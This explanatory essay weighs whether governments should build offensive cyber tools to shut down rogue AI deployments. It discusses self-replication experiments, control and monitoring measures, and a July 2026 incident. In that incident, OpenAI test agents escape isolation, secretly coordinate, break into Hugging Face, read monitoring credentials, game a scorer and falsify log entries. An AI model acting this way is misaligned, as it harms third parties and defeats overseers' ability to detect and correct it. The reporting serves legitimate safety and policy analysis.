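# Should governments build offensive cyber tools to shut down rogue AI systems?

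## What is a rogue AI deployment, and what would it take to disable one?

A rogue AI deployment is a running AI system that its rightful operator no longer controls, or that criminals operate to do harm. A deployment is a model running on a set of computers, along with the software that lets it take actions. A model stored on a disk does nothing until it is run, so stopping a rogue deployment means dealing with the machines that run it. Those machines nearly always belong to someone, such as a cloud company, the laboratory that built the model, or a firm that doesn't know an intruder got into its servers. The host is whoever owns or runs the machines.

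The term "rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, where it means a deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. The essay's examples include a model that copies itself to unmonitored servers and a thief who runs a stolen model in a private data centre. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, uses the term more narrowly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to mean a set of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission".

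Neither version quite fits a government's problem. Suppose a gang uses an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The gang has stolen nothing and knows the system is running, but the police would still want to shut it down. The definition used here is therefore wider and includes systems run by criminals, though these call for rather different responses from the other systems it covers.

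### Three cases

An *escaped system* is an AI system that is no longer under its developer's control, without anyone having intended this. This has happened outside the laboratory at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the AI repository Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, 2026).

How hard a rogue AI system is to prevent or shut down depends on where it runs. It may be running without authorisation inside the developer's own data centre, or it may have copied itself to outside hardware. Redwood Research suspects that it is harder to stop a system from going rogue inside the data centre than from copying itself out, because a developer can cap uploads and so catch a huge model file as it leaves. But a system inside the data centre is easier to shut down, because the developer knows where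 the hardware is and can switch it all off.

In early 2026 METR examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and judged that they could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped or deceived, supports this judgment. Surviving a high-priority effort to shut them down appeared well beyond the abilities the agents had shown. METR expected robustness to rise substantially within months, and its assessment is now about nine months old.

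A *criminal system* is operated by criminals, on computers they have hacked or rented, often under a false name. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a March 2026 study of AI systems that could run hacking campaigns on their own, Ee, Rosen and colleagues point out that human operators can set up the machines beforehand and restore the system after a shutdown. But each time the operators intervene, they give investigators another chance to identify them. Arresting the operators is therefore a possible remedy, which it is not for an escaped system, because that has no operator.

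A *spread system* has copied itself across many machines in many places, with no single owner to contact. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, considers the extreme version, a "globally distributed" AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Nobody has seen such a system, and the nearest evidence is modest. In a test by the research group Palisade, some models copied themselves to another computer on a controlled network after the researchers told them to, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

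The cases can run into one another. Criminals may lose control of their own system, and an escaped system may spread.

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is much narrower than "rogue deployment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Only a system that had spread would clearly meet both conditions. A gang's hacking agent doesn't meet the first, because the gang controls it, and the models that reached Hugging Face don't meet the second, because the victim stopped them within days.

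As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues did not think AI systems were capable of this. Models had shown an ability to persist, but only in certain laboratory settings, and they could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks for new customers. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect either that AI systems will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

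*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that control exists at different levels and is always relative to somebody, so one party can lose it while another keeps it. For example, a laboratory may have lost all control over an escaped model while the cloud company hosting it can still shut it down.

### What a deployment needs in order to run

However it began, a rogue deployment depends on a handful of fairly ordinary things. Each is a place to intervene, with quite different results.

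| What it needs | What it is for | What taking it away does |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained parameters, a set of files between tens of gigabytes and terabytes in size | Ends the deployment if no other copy survives; otherwise only a setback |
| Chips | The processors that do the model's calculations | Stops the copies on those chips; the system can resume on others |
| Power | Electricity and cooling for the machines | Stops everything in the building, including innocent customers' work, until the power returns |
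| Network | Links between copies, to any operator and to victims | Isolates each copy, which may go on running where it is |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and accounts for cloud services, banks and tools | Locks the system out of rented services; does little about machines it has hacked |
| Money | Rent for computers, fees for services | Works slowly, as bills go unpaid; hacked machines cost the system nothing |

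If a model has escaped or been stolen, its weights are the obvious target. But a spare copy is hard to target because it needs only disk space. It uses no chips and almost no electricity until a person or program starts it.

Chips are harder to hide. Ee and colleagues guess that the first model able to sustain a professional-grade hacking campaign by itself would need tens to hundreds of Nvidia H100s, a processor built for data centres, or their equivalent. A cloud company should be able to notice a customer using that many. But Ee and colleagues also observe that models small enough to run on a single gaming card have tended to match the best models of six to twelve months earlier, so the number of chips needed for any given level of ability falls fairly quickly.

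Some rogue deployments have no copy of the model's weights. They call a developer's model over the internet through an account, so the developer can shut them down by closing that account. Ee and colleagues expect sophisticated operators to avoid this arrangement for that reason. They also think the first escaped systems might struggle to cover their own costs and could stop running before doing much damage.

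The other difficulty is shutting down the rogue system without disrupting other users. Defenders can do this by closing a single account or cluster of machines, but only if they can identify which one the system is using. If they know only which building it is in, they have to cut power to the whole building.

### Containing a system and removing it

Containment means stopping an AI system from spreading or acting further. Neutralisation means removing it, including every copy that could restart it.

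Suppose a rogue system occupies four servers, three at a cloud company and one at a dental practice. The cloud company disconnects its three from the network, so they can no longer attack anyone or send copies elsewhere. That part of the system is contained, and investigators can study it. To neutralise the whole system, the company must wipe those three servers, and someone must find and wipe the fourth. If nobody does, and the fourth server holds the model's weights, the system can restart from it.

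Confirming that a rogue AI has been neutralised is much harder than confirming that it has been contained, because the defender must rule out copies on all machines, not just check the ones already found. Complete neutralisation may not even be a meaningful goal for a criminal system built on an open-weight model, because the gang can download the same weights again. The authorities can still remove the gang's accounts, servers and customised software, and preferably arrest its members.

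### Three ways for a government to act

The simplest way to disable a rogue deployment is to ask or order the host to switch it off. A legal command to a developer or host to do this is called a shutdown order. The host has the passwords and physical access to the machines, so it can start with limited measures and escalate. Ee and colleagues describe a series of steps from suspending credentials or slowing the chips to an emergency power-off on site. They prefer a physical switch for serious cases, because an AI system with hacking skills might sabotage a digital one. All of these steps assume that the government can identify and reach the host, and that the host will comply.

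If the host will not cooperate, a government can go to court for a warrant that lets police seize servers or take over internet addresses. The police need jurisdiction, or help from a foreign police force that has it.

The remaining option is an offensive cyber operation, which means entering the machines without the host's consent. It is the only option that requires special tools, and it appeals most when the host is hostile, unknown, abroad or too slow. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" so long as the AI systems remain in data centres. They mention cyber weapons only for a system that has spread widely to other computers, as one of several last resorts that deserve research. They are unsure whether such a system can be shut down at all.

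The line between seizure and intrusion is not always clear. Ee and colleagues note that the US Justice Department has used a search-and-seizure warrant to delete malicious software from hundreds of victims' computers. A judge had approved the operation, but that did not amount to consent from the computers' owners. A police action of this sort may use much the same technique as a military or intelligence operation, and differs mostly in who authorises it and who is told about it afterwards.

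Governments have begun to think about the choice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### What an offensive cyber tool consists of

In practice, a government needs several separate capabilities to disable a rogue AI deployment, rather than a single program. Most of the effort goes into capabilities that do not act on the AI system itself.

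Disabling a rogue AI requires finding which physical machines it is running on. Barnett and colleagues mention tracing it through its internet address as one possibility, but warn that tracking it down could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Locating the AI might be the whole difficulty if it has spread across many machines, though the problem doesn't arise if it is running in a known data centre.

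The government next needs a way into the target, usually a flaw in its software or a working login. When the software's maker fixes the flaw or the host changes the password, the government has to find another way in.

Persistent access is a hidden foothold that an intruder keeps in a system to act quickly later. It saves time in a crisis, but someone has to plant it beforehand, on computers not yet involved in any wrongdoing. It works well against a target with a known, fixed location but rather poorly against a rogue AI system, because no one can predict which computers the system will end up on.

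The payload is the part of a cyber tool that produces the effect, for example by deleting the model's weights or stopping the process that runs it. This is often easier than gaining access, at least against a system that does not defend itself. Stopping the process contains the system on that machine but does not neutralise it if there are copies elsewhere.

All of this also requires servers to work from, places to test the payload safely, and staff who know the target's equipment. Ee and colleagues estimate that an offensive campaign takes months to years, from preparation to discovery or exit, although individual steps inside a network can take only hours or days. A full campaign would be too slow to start in an emergency, so the proposals call for a standing capability, with tools, staff, access and legal authority ready beforehand.

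However, governments would keep a standing capability between emergencies, and a foothold in a foreign data centre works just as well against an AI system that its owners fully control. Some strategists would welcome that. Barnett and colleagues summarise a 2025 proposal for states to deter one another from developing destabilising AI systems by threatening to sabotage their projects.

This leaves two questions. Do governments need to be able to enter machines without consent, given what hosts and courts can already do? If they build tools to do this, can anything stop them from using those tools against rival national projects, meaning AI programmes run or backed by a competing state and under its control?

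## Why do some people say governments need offensive tools for this?

The argument for offensive tools rests on four claims:

1. Serious incidents involving rogue AI deployments are likely enough to be worth preparing for.
2. In some of these incidents, the host will be unable or unwilling to act in time.
3. A government could then stop the harm by entering the machines itself.
4. It could do so only with tools it had built beforehand.

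All four have to be true for the argument to work, and people who hold one often do not hold the others.

The claim about likelihood has plenty of support. Former officials and security experts interviewed for Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) expected a major AI-enabled cyberattack, possibly from criminals who lose control of their AI agents. They concluded that companies and agencies should rethink their defences. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could create a botnet, a network of hacked machines, capable of "taking over the entire internet". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), an article in the trade publication CyberScoop, reports that warning and a stronger one from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. Coxon says people could not "unplug"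 a leading model after its release, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. If Coxon is right, no single host could stop such a model, but it is hard to see how a government hacking team could either.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, come closer to asking for weapons. They worry about autonomous hacking agents that armed forces build and then lose control of, and they want research into techniques that "directly degrade or disable" these agents. They suggest feeding the agents corrupted data and luring them into decoy systems. The owner of an infected network could do both without breaking into anyone else's.

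The White House also promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the line as a sign of how far US policy has shifted. But the plan is to use AI to disrupt networks, and a government could carry it out without preparing to disrupt a rogue AI.

### How soon could serious incidents come?

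A study by Ee and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to estimate when highly autonomous cyber-capable agents would arrive. It defines these as AI systems that can run an entire hacking campaign, and keep themselves running, without human supervision. They must also be at least as capable as ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. This is the middle level of a five-level scale from RAND, and corresponds roughly to a cybercrime syndicate. The lowest level is an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, and the highest is a state operation with up to a thousand people and $1 billion.

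To meet the definition, an agent must be skilled at hacking and must also set up its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid shutdown and adapt when defenders respond. Criminals could do some of these tasks for a system they operate, but an escaped system would have to do them all itself.

Ee and colleagues estimated when such agents might arrive by using the time horizon. This is the length of the longest task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured in the hours a human professional would need. They assumed that a full campaign requires a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours. They then projected two existing measurements, one from METR and one from the UK's AI Security Institute, each at its past rate of growth.

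| | Software engineering (METR) | Hacking (AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 6 hours 34 minutes, December 2025 | 1 hour 20 minutes, about mid-2025 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 8 months |
| Doublings needed to reach 192 hours | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Projected date | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Ee and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. If a campaign requires a six-month horizon, the dates move to between 2030 and early 2032. A 50 percent success rate may also be too low, since an attacker who fails at a delicate step may lose the whole operation. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon in the software column falls from over six hours to 55 minutes. But an attacker can often retry easily, in which case a low success rate is good enough.

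The dates are also for the first such agent of any kind, including one that works as its operators intend. Ee and colleagues think operators are unlikely to lose control of early versions.

The estimate now looks too late, because a more recent METR analysis has the software horizon doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the same calculation moves the software date from late 2028 to about mid-2027. If hacking ability grew as quickly, its date would move to late 2027.

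Recent events also support this argument. According to Just Security, leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late autumn. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026), which has a commercial interest in the subject, wrote in August that a model had carried out every stage of a real-world cyberattack on its own. In a later Just Security article, a colleague of Ee's calls the year's hacking incidents "warning shots" and considers misaligned behaviour and failures among interacting agents current problems.

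However, none of these events involved an agent that met the full definition. The Hugging Face break-in lasted days, and the victim ended it. The kind of agent Ee and colleagues describe would keep going for months, find its own computers and survive attempts to remove it. The hacking ability has come sooner than they projected, but there is much less evidence that a system can sustain itself.

Some security experts think the warnings are exaggerated. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says Amodei's prediction is "not a credible warning" because it does not explain how the agents would break in, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement. This is a good objection to the idea that AI will take over the whole internet within a year, but a weaker argument against preparing, since a criminal system that shut down a few hospitals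 for a week would be serious enough to plan for.

### Can AI systems copy and pay for themselves?

Hosts are more likely to fail if a system can spread faster than they can react. The best evidence comes from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the Palisade experiments. The researchers told models to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

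Success rates rose quickly between generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the attempts it did not refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. None of these models had access to its own weights, so they copied Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A small version of Qwen, running on a single data-centre processor, copied itself in 33 percent of the attempts it did not refuse.

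The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, the researchers gave the small Qwen model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the experiment. Each copy generally took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median time companies take to detect an intruder, which was ten days according to a 2024 industry figure.

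The experiment's conditions were much easier than those on the real internet. The researchers built each target with one simple flaw and no active defences, and told the model where to find it. Every target also had a processor large enough to run the model, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle to self-replication in the wild, but they did not test that step.

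The experiment also does not show that models would try this unprompted. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though measured success at self-replication rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about escaped systems, but less so about systems run by criminals, who can tell a model to spread.

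*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) explores whether models can replicate in a different way, by writing a program that builds and trains a new model, which then writes the program in turn. Most of the experiments use tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, and they test the principle rather than any ability to spread across networks. Unlike exact copies, models that reproduced this way could change from one generation to the next.

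There is less evidence that AI systems can pay for their own computing. Renting the processor that ran the small Qwen model costs $1 to $2 an hour, so running one copy all year would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000. This is not much for a system that can commit fraud or do paid work online, but Air and colleagues supplied the machines and did not ask the models to earn anything. Ee and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that diverts a little of the money it makes for its operator and secretly rents servers with it. The agent would also have to get past the cloud companies' identity checks, whereas a system on hacked servers would avoid both the rent and the checks.

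Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks there is "a zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild. His reason is that they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost entirely in data centres. Tait is probably right that the largest models could not run on thousands of ordinary computers, which is what Coxon fears they could do. But smaller models catch up with the largest within a year or so, and the ones that replicated in the Palisade experiments were small. If a powerful system can only run in a data centre, a company can nearly always switch it off, so governments may rarely need to break in.

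There might be exceptions. Ee and colleagues imagine a rogue system sheltering in a weak state and paying officials or militias for protection, much as scam centres do in Myanmar. They consider this highly speculative, because the system would need diplomatic skills well beyond those required for hacking and would probably have to pass as human. A criminal gang could make such an arrangement more easily. More often, the host will not know that anything is wrong, and telling them may be the quickest remedy.

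### Would breaking in stop the harm?

Ee and colleagues divide countermeasures into four layers. "Delay" means slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, for instance by protecting model weights from theft. "Defend" means making targets harder to attack, chiefly by finding and fixing software flaws. "Detect" includes sharing intelligence and setting up decoy computers that reveal when an AI agent is attacking them. "Disrupt" means damaging or stopping an operation already under way, and is the only layer that might require offensive tools.

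Most of what Ee and colleagues propose under "disrupt" relies on companies. Cloud providers and payment firms would check their customers' identities more strictly, including when the customer is an AI agent. Developers would close the accounts of malicious users. Internet providers would isolate infected networks and discard the traffic the agents use to communicate. Police would seize machines under warrant, with help from other countries where necessary. They do not ask states to enter hosts' computers without consent, or to keep persistent access for this purpose.

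One tool under discussion is the "anti-agent weapon", an input designed to make an AI system malfunction or abandon its goal. A defender would leave these inputs where the agent is likely to read them, so they work more like landmines than guided missiles. To build reliable ones, the defender usually needs the model's weights. Getting them is possible if a gang is using a known open-weight model, but unlikely if the system has escaped and its developer is unknown. Without the weights, researchers typically need hundreds or thousands of attempts against the same system, and a real attacker won't wait while they make them. Ee and colleagues call the idea a "speculative moonshot" and do not want defenders to depend on it.

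Barnett and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more open to drastic measures. Their paper is mainly about how governments could halt dangerous AI development, but an appendix lists what governments might need to shut down a system in an emergency. It covers finding the system, limiting its spread, shutting it down as a last resort, and protecting power grids and stock markets from cascading failures. The last resorts include cyber weapons, cutting off parts of the electricity grid, and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. They don't recommend any of these last resorts.

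A cyber weapon would add little if a rogue AI system has spread either very little or very widely. If the system has reached only a few data centres, the hosts can switch it off. If there are many copies on home computers or a botnet, there may be no identifiable target. Barnett and colleagues suggest, however, that tools for recognising AI-generated text might help trace the copies.

A partial success may not last either. Suppose a system has 1,000 copies and a government wipes 900 of them. If every remaining copy and every new one made another copy each hour, a rate within the range seen in the Palisade experiments, the system would be back to 1,000 in under four hours. Real systems would run short of suitable servers and spread more slowly. Even so, a government would have to reach nearly every copy at about the same time, or close the flaw that let the system spread.

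### Do the tools have to exist beforehand?

If a rogue AI system can copy itself within an hour, governments won't have time to start looking for a way into its machines after the alarm, so they have reason to prepare in advance. The officials and analysts in the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues ran in 2025 wanted a plan and the capability to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and they said the United States had neither.

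But they wanted to shut systems down in partnership with the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign, and did not ask specifically for hacking tools. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a reliable way to tell who was behind an attack. In the scenario they were given, AI agents had already spread around the world, so their answers are useful evidence of what officials would want in such a crisis, but not of how likely one is.

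Barnett and colleagues similarly insist that governments must develop the necessary infrastructure before they need it, but they mean tracking AI chips and building controls into the hardware. They judge that governments could start tracking chip shipments now, but that chips that securely report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. Better records of where the chips are would help with any kind of shutdown.

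There is broad agreement that governments should prepare for rogue AI systems, but much less agreement that they should prepare to hack into the computers running them. Offensive tools are also harder to keep ready than a list of phone numbers at cloud companies.

### When would an offensive tool add anything?

An offensive tool is worth having only for incidents that other methods would not resolve. Three conditions must hold at once:

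- The government has located the deployment. It cannot enter machines it has not found.
- No host will act in time, even under a legal order. If the host will act, the government does not need to break in.
- The tool works, and does less damage than the deployment would have done.

Each of the first two conditions makes the other less likely. Once investigators know where a machine is, they can usually find out who owns it or supplies its internet connection, and one of them can disconnect it. The remaining incidents are mostly ones in which the host is hostile, corrupt, out of reach or very slow to respond.

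The damage is hard to predict. The machines may also be doing legitimate work for other people, and the owner's government may take the intrusion for an attack. Participants in the RAND exercises saw how much their response depended on who was behind an attack. They would have treated a cyberattack by China as an act of war but sought China's help against a rogue AI, and they did not think they could do both. A government that found foreign hackers in its data centres would be similarly unsure of their motives.

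If the tool is itself an AI agent, its operators might lose control of it too. The later Just Security article warns that this could be much more dangerous than the Hugging Face incident, because the agent would already have orders to attack real targets.

The example below starts with 100 serious incidents and uses hypothetical numbers to show how quickly the total falls when the conditions are combined.

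| Out of 100 imagined incidents | Middle case | Hosts do well | Hosts do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government locates the deployment in time | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Of those, no host acts in time | 12 | 4 | 25 |
| Of those, the tool works without doing greater damage | 4 | 1 | 15 |

In the middle case, the government does not find 40 of the deployments in time, and hosts deal with another 48. The tool helps with 4 of the remaining 12 and fails or makes things worse in the other 8.

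The same numbers can be used to compare ways of spending money. If better tracing raised the number of located deployments from 60 to 80, and nothing else changed, hosts would stop another 16 incidents and the offensive tool would stop about one more. If instead hosts became more responsive and failed in only 6 of the 60 located cases, the tool would help in 2 incidents rather than 4.

Counting incidents may understate the case for the tool, however, because a system that a hostile host is deliberately protecting could be more dangerous than average. If one of the 4 incidents would have killed thousands of people, the tool could justify its cost even if governments almost never used it. Supporters of offensive tools would do best to argue from a few very bad cases.

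### Are defence and resilience enough?

The experts in Johnson's article would spend the money on defence. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, takes the recent incidents seriously but complains that people are using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when they should be strengthening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wants companies to monitor their AI agents for unusual behaviour and restrict their permissions, even if this makes the agents slower or less capable.

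These measures would make escapes less likely and are probably worth having whatever governments decide about offensive tools. But they depend on a company wanting to control its agents. A gang running an open-weight model will not restrict the model's permissions, so potential victims have to protect themselves, and many are slow to do so. Ee and colleagues cite an industry report in which organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after five days on average.

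Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, has said governments won't have a "patch army" to fix every vulnerable system. According to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine* (2026), Canadian officials are therefore working out which basic services they would have to preserve in an extreme disruption, such as losing internet access for up to three months. They call the project "Minimum Viable Canada".

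Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a broader argument for resilience in the race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Many people expect the first country to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and Frelinger and Mueller think a race driven by that belief is dangerous. Drawing on how the Cold War nuclear rivalry became more stable, they want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

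The strategy is about rival states and does not rule out offensive tools, since some of those countermeasures might be offensive. But its case for resilience also applies to rogue AI. A hospital that can operate without its network is better protected against an escaped AI system, a criminal gang or a foreign army, even if its managers do not know which one is attacking. According to a July 2026 RAND paper, countries that cope well with AI incidents may also gain a strategic advantage, which would give them a selfish reason to invest in resilience.

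Resilience does not stop a rogue deployment. A system that cannot shut down a hospital may keep stealing money or looking for easier targets. But resilience does not depend on finding the system, so it could reduce the harm even in the 40 imagined incidents where an offensive tool would have no target.

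## How have AI systems that escaped control been stopped so far?

The best-documented real incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which the companies involved ended themselves. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when agents running those models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers regard this as the first real-world loss of control. They are using the term more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report* does.

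The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but OpenAI had turned off its hacking safeguards for the test. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

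### Who switched off what?

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. On-call staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and let the evaluation continue |
| 5–7 July | The agents have overloaded an internal server. OpenAI takes it offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it, then restarts the evaluations |
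| 9–13 July | The intrusion. Agents use outside companies' services from 9 July and enter Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new internal alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs |
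| 20 July | The two companies link their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that they have shut down everything running the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference (running a trained model) on the main research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more saved version from the same family and shuts it down |

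Hugging Face acted first, after its monitoring system, which uses AI models to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also reported the attack to the police.

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. A government response team could run into the same problem, which would be easy to fix in advance.

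Hugging Face removed the agents about two days after they first got data out of its production systems. That is quick compared with the ten-day median for detecting intruders, but the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and the agents had not discussed running out of budget. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so nobody there could have been trying to stop it. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

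The lockout protected Hugging Face but could not stop the agents, because the models were running on OpenAI's computers. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs that afternoon. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to pass messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They later wiped or rebuilt the compromised machines.

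Dealing with the models themselves took longer. If OpenAI's staff had shut everything down by 23 July, it isn't clear what was still running on the 25th. They also missed one saved version until the 29th because it was getting little use. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. An outside government would have had a much harder job than OpenAI, which owned the systems and had all the passwords but still took ten days from the alert to find the last version.

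### How much of the delay was detection?

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Roughly 97 percent of the delay of about eight and a half days came before the alert.

The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and staff did not connect it to the attack on Hugging Face until the next day. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Depending on when Hugging Face found that name, the two companies could have identified the source days sooner by exchanging evidence earlier.

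OpenAI had also missed earlier chances, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June detected the activity 22 days before the final shutdown began. On-call staff correctly traced it to an evaluation but wrongly let it continue.

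When the server failed in early July, the people in charge of incident response still did not realise that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A government tool for entering other people's computers would not have helped with any of this. The company that owned the computers had the authority to act but did not put together the evidence it had.

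### Do the two accounts agree?

The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat on the evaluation by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents already had a way to produce the answers, having worked it out within hours of finding one another. In this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept the answers as honestly earned.

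The agents thought the scorer checked how they got their answers, but it did not. They could have submitted the answers and received full marks, so nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from what they needed to pass the test.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified records. This difference matters more for stopping a rogue system, because responders depend on logs. OpenAI found that agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7 percent. The faked entries were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer rather than people. More careful fakes would have been harder to find, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule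 out that they missed some.

Their review has other limits. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information. There was too much material for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not be sure it was honest. The review also did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates from 19 July onwards come largely from OpenAI's own account.

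### What emergency stops do companies have now?

OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.

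The pause rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff correctly identified what a run was doing but saw no need to stop it. They would now need a reason to let such a run continue. The rule would also have helped on 19 July if staff had ranked the alert as severe. Even if the notification and the decision had each taken 30 minutes, staff would have paused the runs shortly after 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43.

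OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely, and the next incident may look different.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage, which matters because an emergency stop is of little use against an attack that the monitors miss. In one test using 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

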